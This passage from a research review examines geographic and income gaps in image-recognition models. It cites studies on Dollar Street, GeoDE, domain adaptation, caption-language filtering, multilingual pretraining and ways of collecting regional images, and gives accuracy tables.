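| Top-1 accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 77.0% |
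| Regional gap | 17.1 points | 5.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

The GeoDE columns are better evidence than the Dollar Street ones, because the model had trained on no GeoDE photographs. The gap on GeoDE fell by two-thirds. Gaps usually shrink as accuracy rises, but that explains only some of the fall. If the best and worst regions lie equally far above and below the average, the odds of a correct answer in the best region were about 1.24 times those in the worst before retraining and 1.10 times afterwards. On Dollar Street the same rough calculation gives a fall from 2.7 to 1.4. Training on Dollar Street may have helped more here than training on GeoDE did in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment because Dollar Street includes much poorer homes.

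The original model could answer with any of 1,000 ImageNet classes, while a last layer retrained on Dollar Street would rarely answer with a class outside that dataset. This probably explains much of the 53-point jump and could have helped on GeoDE too. The 3.2-point fall on GeoDE is also not much larger than chance could produce. Richards and colleagues call the experiment a first step.

Five standard techniques for making models more robust without new photographs, such as blending or distorting the training images, had effects on a ResNet-50's Dollar Street gap ranging from a 1.7-point reduction to a 1.0-point increase. By comparison, retraining the last layer on Dollar Street lowered the vision transformer's gap by 11.7 points.

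### Using photographs without labels

Labelling photographs takes time, so researchers have tried to adapt models to a new region without labels from it. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a model trains on labelled photographs from one place and unlabelled ones from another. One common method trains a second program to predict which place an image came from, and adjusts the first model's description of images until the second program can no longer tell. In another method, self-training, the model labels the new photographs itself and trains on the labels it is most confident about.

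Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022) tested four such methods in *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* They used 58 Dollar Street categories, with 2,930 labelled photographs from North America and Europe and 8,813 from Africa, Asia and South America. They repeated the test on a cleaned-up part of GeoYFCC, the Flickr collection. Kalluri and colleagues ran eight methods on GeoNet, which has Flickr photographs from the United States and Asia of 600 kinds of object and 205 kinds of scene.

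The table gives accuracy on the new region for a ResNet-50 trained in each of three ways.

| Test | Labels from the old region only | Best adaptation method | Labels from the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street: North America and Europe to Africa, Asia and South America | 54.7% | 58.7% | 67.7% |
| GeoYFCC: North America to Asia, Australia and South America | 42.9% | 45.2% | 56.8% |
| GeoNet objects: United States to Asia | 37.0% | 36.7% | 60.4% |
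| GeoNet scenes: United States to Asia | 36.3% | 34.7% | 49.6% |

Adaptation recovered about a third of the possible gain on Dollar Street and a sixth on GeoYFCC. The best method on both was a simple form of self-training that used only labels the model predicted with at least 90% confidence. On GeoNet, all eight methods did worse than no adaptation, both from the United States to Asia and from Asia to the United States.

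The adaptation methods in Prabhu and colleagues' test did poorly even though they trained on unlabelled versions of the test photographs. One reason may be that a model is most confident about new photographs that resemble those it first trained on. It would then label the steel stoves in Asian kitchens correctly and learn little about the clay ones.

The last column is also relevant to the missing control. In the Dollar Street row, both training sets come from the same project with the same labels, so style cannot explain the 13-point advantage of training on the new region. Quantity might, because the model with the new region's labels had about 7,000 training photographs and the other had about 2,600. In GeoNet's object test, the model trained on Asian photographs did 23 points better on Asian pictures than the model trained on American ones, even though it had less than half as many training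 photographs (68,722 against 154,908).

GeoNet also found a gap in the opposite direction. A model trained on Asian photographs scored 40.4% on American objects, compared with 56.4% for a model trained on American photographs, so the gap doesn't arise simply because Asian photographs are harder. Models do badly on photographs that differ from those they were trained on, which for most standard collections means photographs from outside North America and Europe.

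Even unlabelled photographs of household objects from poor countries are scarce on Flickr, so most of the work of building a collection is taking the photographs.

### How many labelled photographs it takes

A very small number of labels from the right place can make a large difference. *The Inclusive Images Competition* (Sculley, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest that Google researchers held in 2018 to encourage models that work in places their training data covers poorly. Contestants received 1.7 million Open Images photographs, mostly from North America and Western Europe, and could not use outside data, pretrained models or location information. The organisers scored the models on two sets of photographs from other parts of the world, one public and one hidden until the end.

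The organisers released correct labels for 1,000 photographs from the public test set. Ostyakov and Nikolenko (2019) describe their winning method in *Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift*. They trained several networks on the 1.7 million pictures, then retrained the last layer of each on the 1,000 labelled photographs, sometimes mixed with pictures from the original set.

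A photograph in the contest could have several of 7,178 labels, so the score was not simple accuracy. It combined precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that it finds), with more weight on recall:

F₂ = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. The table compares groups of networks retrained in different ways.

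| Last layer retrained on | Original geography | Public test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no retraining) | 0.741 | 0.336 | 0.248 |
| The 1,000 new labels only | 0.358 | 0.573 | 0.382 |
| Half new labels, half original pictures | 0.715 | 0.550 | 0.347 |
| Winning combination of all groups | 0.625 | 0.576 | 0.392 |

Training on the 1,000 labels alone raised the score on the hidden test by half but halved the score on the original geography. Mixing in original pictures kept nearly all of the original performance and about three-quarters of the gain on the hidden test. For a company that serves customers everywhere, the mixture is the better choice, although only the hidden test counted in the contest.

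Ostyakov and Nikolenko doubt that the networks learned much about how things look in other countries. When they inspected the pictures, most objects looked much the same in each set, but the labels occurred at very different rates. They think the new labels mainly adjusted the last layer to these different rates. They also point out that the two test sets had similar geography, which made the 1,000 labels unusually useful.

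When Kalluri and colleagues balanced the number of pictures per class in GeoNet, the loss in moving from the United States to Asia shrank from 19.4 points to 15.4 for objects and from 20.1 to 12.9 for scenes. Label frequencies therefore account for about a fifth of the loss for objects and about a third for scenes, and the rest comes from how things and their surroundings look. The contest's thousands of overlapping labels, such as "vehicle" and "Boeing 737 next generation", may have made frequencies matter more there.

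Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied whether bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning, using photographs of faces and everyday scenes as well as Dollar Street. They found that a fine-tuned model can inherit such bias, but that fairly small changes to the mix of fine-tuning photographs correct for it, often with almost no loss of accuracy. In one test, they fine-tuned a model pretrained to tell men from women in photographs of faces. Its gender bias fell to the level of a comparison model's after about 512 fine-tuning photographs when the task was to spot earrings, and after about 4,096 when it was to spot bags under the eyes. Those figures concern gender, not region, but the overall finding supports spending a small budget on fine-tuning.

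### Equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy

Bell and Sagun (2022) found in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* that training on the same number of photographs from each income group can leave a larger performance gap between the groups than the photographs themselves would explain.

Their method trains a separate model on each group, which shows how hard each group is on its own, and then one model on all groups together. The amplification factor is

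k = gap in the joint model ÷ gap between the separate models

Suppose that separate models score 80% on rich homes and 70% on poor ones, and a joint model scores 84% and 69%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 15, a factor of k = 1.5. Bell and Sagun attribute such widening to neural networks tending to learn simple patterns first, which leads a joint model to favour the group that is easier to classify. When they balanced the four income quartiles in Dollar Street, the joint model still had a larger gap than the separate models.

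This suggests giving harder groups more than an equal share of the training photographs. Bell and Sagun tried collecting more data and repeating existing examples, and describe the early results as positive. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues' flat result across incomes may mean the effect is small in some set-ups, but their test was too small to rule out a gap of several points.

Reweighting the photographs already in the set has worked less well. Jindal and colleagues divided each photograph's training error by the household's income, so a mistake at an income of $50 counted 40 times as much as one at $2,000. Accuracy varied less across incomes, but VGG16's overall accuracy fell from 81.6% to 75.6%.

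They also tried focal loss, which gives less weight to photographs that the model already labels correctly and confidently. In its best version, accuracy across incomes ranged from 82.5% to 87.5%, compared with 82.5% to 90% before. The gap narrowed because the highest accuracy fell, with no gain for the homes where accuracy was lowest.

### Choosing which countries to photograph

Photographs cost more than a dollar each, so collecting them for every topic in every country is expensive. In *Annotations on a Budget*, Ignat, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the countries and topics where new photographs would add the most. They combined Dollar Street and GeoDE and kept each topic-country pair with at least ten pictures, such as toothbrushes in Malawi, which left 1,501 pairs across 94 topics and 52 countries.

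Three vision-language models turned each photograph into a vector. For each pair, the team compared the average vector with the average for pictures of the same topic from ImageNet and LAION. They marked a pair as needing more photographs if its similarity was below average in all three models, which was true of 422 pairs, or 28%. At GeoDE's price, collecting 54 pictures (the average number per pair) for each marked pair would cost about $25,000, compared with $87,000 for all 1,501 pairs.

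Poorly covered countries such as Burundi had the most marked topics, but the United States had five: medicine, spices, ceilings, clothes and makeup. The saving is also smaller than it looks, because Ignat and colleagues had to leave out 3,329 other pairs that had fewer than ten pictures, and they say those need photographs too.

They then tested whether one country's photographs can stand in for another's. For each topic they picked a country at random and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's vectors, replacing between none and all of that country's training pictures with pictures from other countries or the web. With no replacements, accuracy was 91.1%. It fell least with pictures from countries where the topic looks similar, more with web pictures, and generally most with pictures from countries where the topic looks different. When they removed half or more of the original pictures, adding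 web pictures or pictures from dissimilar countries could be worse than adding nothing. They report accuracy but not the gap between countries.

Photographs from nearby countries were no more alike than photographs from distant ones. The correlation between distance and similarity was −0.01, and Tunisia's photographs were more similar to Bolivia's (0.94) than to Austria's (0.80). Many collections pick one or two countries to represent each continent, so they may miss much of the variety.

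The similarity scores should be read with some caution because they cover the whole photograph. Two identical toothbrushes can score as different if one is in a plastic cup and the other is on a plank. The scores also combine two collections. Burundi, which had the lowest average similarity to other countries, appears only in Dollar Street, and Argentina, which had the highest, appears only in GeoDE. Since the two collections are easy to tell apart, some of the apparent difference between Burundi and Argentina may come from the difference between Gapminder's photographers and Appen's instructions.

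## Does changing the pretraining data do more than a small collection?

GeoDE has 61,940 photographs, and Google drew the training data for SigLIP 2 from a pool of 10 billion images. If the developers had added all of GeoDE to that pool, it would have made up about one image in 160,000. SigLIP 2 processed about 32,000 pairs at each training step, so a GeoDE photograph would have appeared roughly once every five steps. To change what a model learns in pretraining, developers have to change which web pictures they keep, and most developers discard the majority of those pictures.

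### How filters choose web pictures

Web image sets pair each picture with its alt text, the description a web page stores for people who use screen readers. This text is often missing or useless. *Who's in and who's out?* cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text and another tenth or so had text such as "blank". Developers therefore have to filter the data, and they commonly do so in two ways.

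OpenAI trained CLIP on data filtered to remove images whose captions were not in English. Google did the same for the original SigLIP.

A similarity filter uses an existing model, usually OpenAI's CLIP, to score how well a picture matches its caption, and keeps the pair if the score is above a threshold. The threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of its successor. DataComp instead kept the best-scoring 30% of pairs. Because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, an accurate Tamil caption can get a low score.

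Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated DataComp's filtering on 12.8 million image-caption pairs. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, English made up 35.5% before filtering, and 48% of the English captions passed, compared with 30% overall. English must therefore have risen to about 57% of the remaining captions, and only about 20% of the captions in other languages can have passed. Spanish, Dutch, French and German captions passed at higher rates than those in most languages from outside Europe. Languages that were already scarce tended to lose a larger share of their captions, a pattern that Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification".

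Hong and colleagues also sorted the pairs by the country ending of the web address and by the location of the server. Western countries had higher pass rates on both measures. But a Kenyan hotel may keep its website on a server in Virginia, so neither measure is a good guide to where a photograph was taken. When they looked at English captions alone, the difference between Western and other countries shrank and sometimes disappeared, so much of the loss seems to come from language. Some may also come from poor alt text on websites, which they could not separate from bias in CLIP.

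The filter also favours stock photo sites, which had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. Their photographs come with careful English descriptions, but few show ordinary homes in countries such as Burundi.

### English captions against the whole web

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) reports the cleanest test of the language filter. The team trained the same mid-sized SigLIP model on three versions of WebLI, Google's private web collection. One version had only image-caption pairs with English captions, another had pairs in every language, and the third had those same pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion pairs, and the team trained three models per version to see how much scores varied by chance. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy.

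| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Naming the concepts in MaRVL's photographs | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

Training on English data instead of translated global data raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered accuracy on all four geographically diverse tests. For example, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. Collections such as Dollar Street are valuable here because a developer who tested only on ImageNet would choose the English data and miss the drop in accuracy elsewhere.

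The gains on household objects are small, though. The Dollar Street score rose by 1.4 points with translation and by only 0.3 without it, which is within the variation between runs. One likely reason is that the test uses English labels, and a model that learned what a stove looks like from Turkish captions may not connect it with the English word. Pouget and colleagues avoided the language problem by testing only the image part of the model. They gave it ten labelled photographs from each of GeoDE's six regions and had it guess the region of new ones. The English-only model was right 32.0% of the time and the untranslated global model 40.5%. The global models had learned more about how places differ, but this test doesn't show whether they were better at recognising objects.

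Accuracy improved most on photographs from poorer homes. On Dollar Street, the English-only model's accuracy was 29.9% for the lowest income group and 62.4% for the highest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated global data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. Some of that narrowing may come from lower accuracy on richer homes, since accuracy on photographs from North America and Europe dropped.

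Some tests that sound suitable do not detect the difference. Crossmodal-3600 has 3,600 photographs with captions in 36 languages, but the three kinds of model did not differ significantly on its English captions. Its photographs come from Open Images, and Pouget and colleagues think tourists took most of those from outside the West. Of the 100 pictures for the Arab world, 12 show cars. According to *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, two-thirds of the 23 benchmarks it covers rely on translation. A test translated from English usually keeps the original pictures, so it can test whether a model reads Turkish without testing whether it recognises a Turkish kitchen.

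Pouget and colleagues then tried to keep both the landmark gain and ImageNet accuracy. They pretrained on translated global data for five-sixths of the training run and switched to English data for the rest. ImageNet accuracy returned to 70.3%, level with the English-only model, but landmark accuracy was 45.9%, so only about a third of the 5.6-point gain survived. Mixing the two sets throughout, with five parts English to one part global, gave the same ImageNet accuracy and slightly higher landmark accuracy, at 46.4%. For a developer who already has a global model, switching late takes much less compute, because about 50,000 steps are often enough and training from scratch takes more than 12 times as much. The comparison uses landmarks, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in the income gap would survive the English stage.

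Fine-tuning on a small collection raised Dollar Street scores much more than any of these changes to pretraining. Richards and colleagues retrained a model's last layer on Dollar Street and it reached 76.8%, whereas no SigLIP 2 model of any size scored above 57.2% zero-shot. The retrained model had learned Gapminder's labels, which a model is unlikely to learn from any amount of web data. On GeoDE, whose labels are plainer, web pretraining did better. Pouget and colleagues' English-only model scored 91.8% with no fine-tuning, while Ramaswamy and colleagues' ResNet reached 87.8% after training on GeoDE photographs. The two models had different architectures and were tested on different photographs, so the four-point difference is only a rough guide.

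### Translating before filtering

If CLIP-style filters drop images because of the language of their captions, translating the captions before filtering should bring some back. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, using 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's pool. They translated every caption into English with a free model that covers 200 languages, rescored the pairs and kept those with the highest scores. They mainly scored the pairs with a network built for filtering, which worked better than OpenAI's CLIP.

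English captions made up about a third of the raw pool, but 58% of the best-scoring 20% before translation and 43% after it. Only two-thirds of the images were the same in both selections, so translation changed the images in the training set as well as the captions.

The team trained a small CLIP model on each selection, and every model processed 128 million image-text pairs, including repeats. GeoDE accuracy here is for the region where each model did worst.

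| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pairs, original captions | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same pictures, captions translated afterwards | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Best pairs after translating everything | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Best pairs with English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Both selections together, original and translated | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% |

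Translating the captions of pictures already chosen made the model worse, probably because the translations contain errors. The gain came from selecting pictures again after translation, which let in different ones. To check whether the pictures alone were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues kept the new pictures and replaced their captions with ones written by a captioning model. GeoDE accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.6%, still slightly above the original selection's 68.8%, while ImageNet accuracy fell below the original selection's. The new pictures may therefore explain part of the gain on GeoDE, but the experiment is hard to interpret because the captioning model had seen few non-English examples.

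The study's most often quoted result is that translating the captions raised accuracy on GeoDE by 5.5 points for Africa, against 4.2 on average. This compares the best-scoring 30% of pairs with and without translation. But 30% was a poor cut-off for the original captions, which gave 68.8% accuracy in the worst region when 20% of pairs were kept, instead of 66.3%. With each method at its better cut-off for GeoDE, the gain in the worst region is about 3 points. Europe had the second-largest gain after Africa. If the average treats the six regions equally, Europe gained at least 3.9 points, and the gap between Africa and Europe narrowed by at most about 1.6 points. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose for every income group.

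Global data raised ImageNet accuracy in this study and lowered it in Pouget and colleagues', probably because the teams had different amounts of good English data. In this study, a model trained on only 16 million English pairs saw each picture eight times, so new pictures from anywhere helped more than another repeat. Pouget and colleagues used Google's collection, which is so large that every non-English pair displaced a fresh English one. Data quality also matters. When they used a model trained on global data to filter out the worst-matched 60% of pairs, the loss on ImageNet shrank from 2.1 points to 0.6, and the gain on Dollar Street was 2.2 points. That check used one model per version, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

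*Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) recommends training on captions by native speakers where possible, because people writing in different languages mention different things about a picture. A translated caption keeps some of these differences but probably loses words such as *siheyuan*, which has no one-word English equivalent.

### Is it the mix or the size?

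Newer models differ from their predecessors in size, training method and data, so it is hard to tell which change caused an improvement. For *SigLIP 2*, Google followed the advice of Pouget and colleagues and took 90% of the pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages. The SigLIP 2 report has no experiment that changes only this mix, but it allows a rough comparison with mSigLIP, a multilingual version of the original SigLIP. All three models below have an image component of the same size and divide each picture into 256 patches.

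| Model | Training captions | ImageNet | Dollar Street | GeoDE | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | English | 82.2% | 55.1% | 94.7% | 30.5 points |
| mSigLIP | Many languages | 80.8% | 54.2% | 94.3% | 31.6 points |
| SigLIP 2 | 90% English pages | 83.4% | 55.8% | 95.0% | 28.4 points |

mSigLIP did worse than the English model on every test, including the two diverse collections, and its income gap was slightly larger. That is awkward for the view that more languages automatically mean better recognition in poorer places. It does fit Pouget and colleagues' result that untranslated global data barely helped on Dollar Street. SigLIP 2 beat both, but Google had also added new training objectives, so the 10% may have contributed little.

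The same report shows that targeted data selection can reduce the bias it targets. Google filtered SigLIP 2's data to weaken associations between gender and other attributes, such as occupation, but did not filter it for income or region. One test measures how far a model prefers to match random objects, such as cars, with men rather than women. For one mid-sized model, this bias fell from 35.5% to 7.3%, while the income gap moved only from 32.0 points to 31.1.

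*Meta CLIP 2*, Meta's website for its multilingual model, calls the English penalty the "curse of multilinguality". The developers dropped the English-trained similarity filter. For each of 329 languages that have a Wikipedia, they compiled a word list, partly from article titles, and searched captions in that language for words on the list. A Swahili caption can be included this way without passing an English-trained filter, although a language with a small Wikipedia will have a short list. The resulting set has 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English, according to the project's slides, *MetaCLIP 2*.

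On this data, models up to a size called ViT-L/14 did worse in English than their English-only counterparts. *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, 2025) reported that the next size up, ViT-H/14, beat its English-only counterpart on ImageNet by 0.8%. Small models may lack the capacity to learn everything, so each added language takes room from English. The larger model also processed about 2.3 times as many pairs in training as its English-only counterpart, so the result shows that extra size and training can offset the loss in English, not that adding languages causes no loss.

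The best evidence for the effect of scale alone comes from Wang (2026), who compared models trained on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion examples. The models had to identify where a photograph was taken after seeing ten examples per place. On Dollar Street, the error rate fell from 77.7% to 75.8% and then to 72.1%, so the second tenfold increase helped about twice as much as the first. The error in identifying the region of GeoDE photographs also fell more at the second step, from 61.1% to 60.8% and then to 59.2%. The error in identifying their country fell by 1.3 points and then by only 0.1. For a model of a different size, the ImageNet error fell from 32.4% to 29.8% and then only to 29.3%. Rare things appear only a handful of times even in a billion pictures, so it makes sense that ImageNet levels off first.

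Few developers can collect a hundred billion examples, and a 3.7-point improvement is small for ten times the data. Pouget and colleagues reduced the income gap by 5 points without adding data or enlarging the model. Bigger models and more data have raised accuracy for everyone, but neither narrowed the regional gap in tests by Richards and colleagues. The evidence favours choosing the data carefully over scaling up as a way to narrow the gap. However, most of this evidence comes from Google's private collection, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on the same pictures.

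### Crawling, commissioning or generating regional pictures

A developer who wants more pictures from one region can search the web for them, pay or ask people to take them, or have an image generator produce them. In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) tried all three for Southeast Asia in a project called SEA-VL, and had people from the region judge the results. They estimate that only 0.12% of the 3 million pictures in CC3M, a Google dataset, are relevant to Southeast Asian cultures, or about 3,600, and only 0.05% of the 11.5 million in WIT, a dataset of pictures from Wikipedia.

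The volunteers could submit only pictures they owned. They recorded where they had taken each one, captioned it in English and in their native language, and hid faces and number plates. At least two other people then checked every picture and rated its cultural relevance from 1 to 5, with another checker if the two disagreed too much. This process gives the best information about each picture, but it is slow, and the team notes that volunteers' enthusiasm for such projects tends to fade.

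For crawling, the team gathered reference pictures that were clearly relevant and compared each web picture with all of them. A picture x stays if

(1/n) × [sim(x, z₁) + … + sim(x, zₙ)] ≥ ρ

where z₁ to zₙ are the reference pictures, sim is the similarity between two pictures' vectors, and ρ is a threshold the team tuned. A further step removed near-duplicates. The judges found about 85% of the crawled pictures relevant, and crawling took less time and money than crowdsourcing.

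Because the score is an average, a picture that closely matches one unusual reference but none of the others scores low, so the filter probably favors pictures that look typical of the region as a whole. The finished collection has 1.28 million pictures, with more than 50 times as many Southeast Asian pictures as any earlier set. The team estimates that about 80% of the collection is relevant, which would leave some 250,000 irrelevant pictures, four times the size of GeoDE. That much noise is tolerable in training data but would make the collection unusable as a test set.

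Crawling also finds only what people have posted. Few of Flickr's photographs from Africa show homes, for example, and better filtering cannot supply images that nobody has uploaded. SEA-VL also had to use English captions because automatic captions in Southeast Asian languages were too poor.

Generated pictures did worst. The judges found them unreliable, often missing the details of local traditions. *The World Wide recipe* (2024), which describes the World Wide Dishes collection, reports that image generators also tend to reproduce stereotyped settings for food. The collection's terms of use forbid using the data to write prompts for generating training images. Generators have improved a great deal since, and fine-tuning on generated pictures raised a small model's score on NormViz, the test of social customs. But a generator learns from the same web pictures as the models it would help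 to train. If those include few Burundian stoves, the generator's pictures of them will be guesses, and a model trained on those pictures would learn the guesses.
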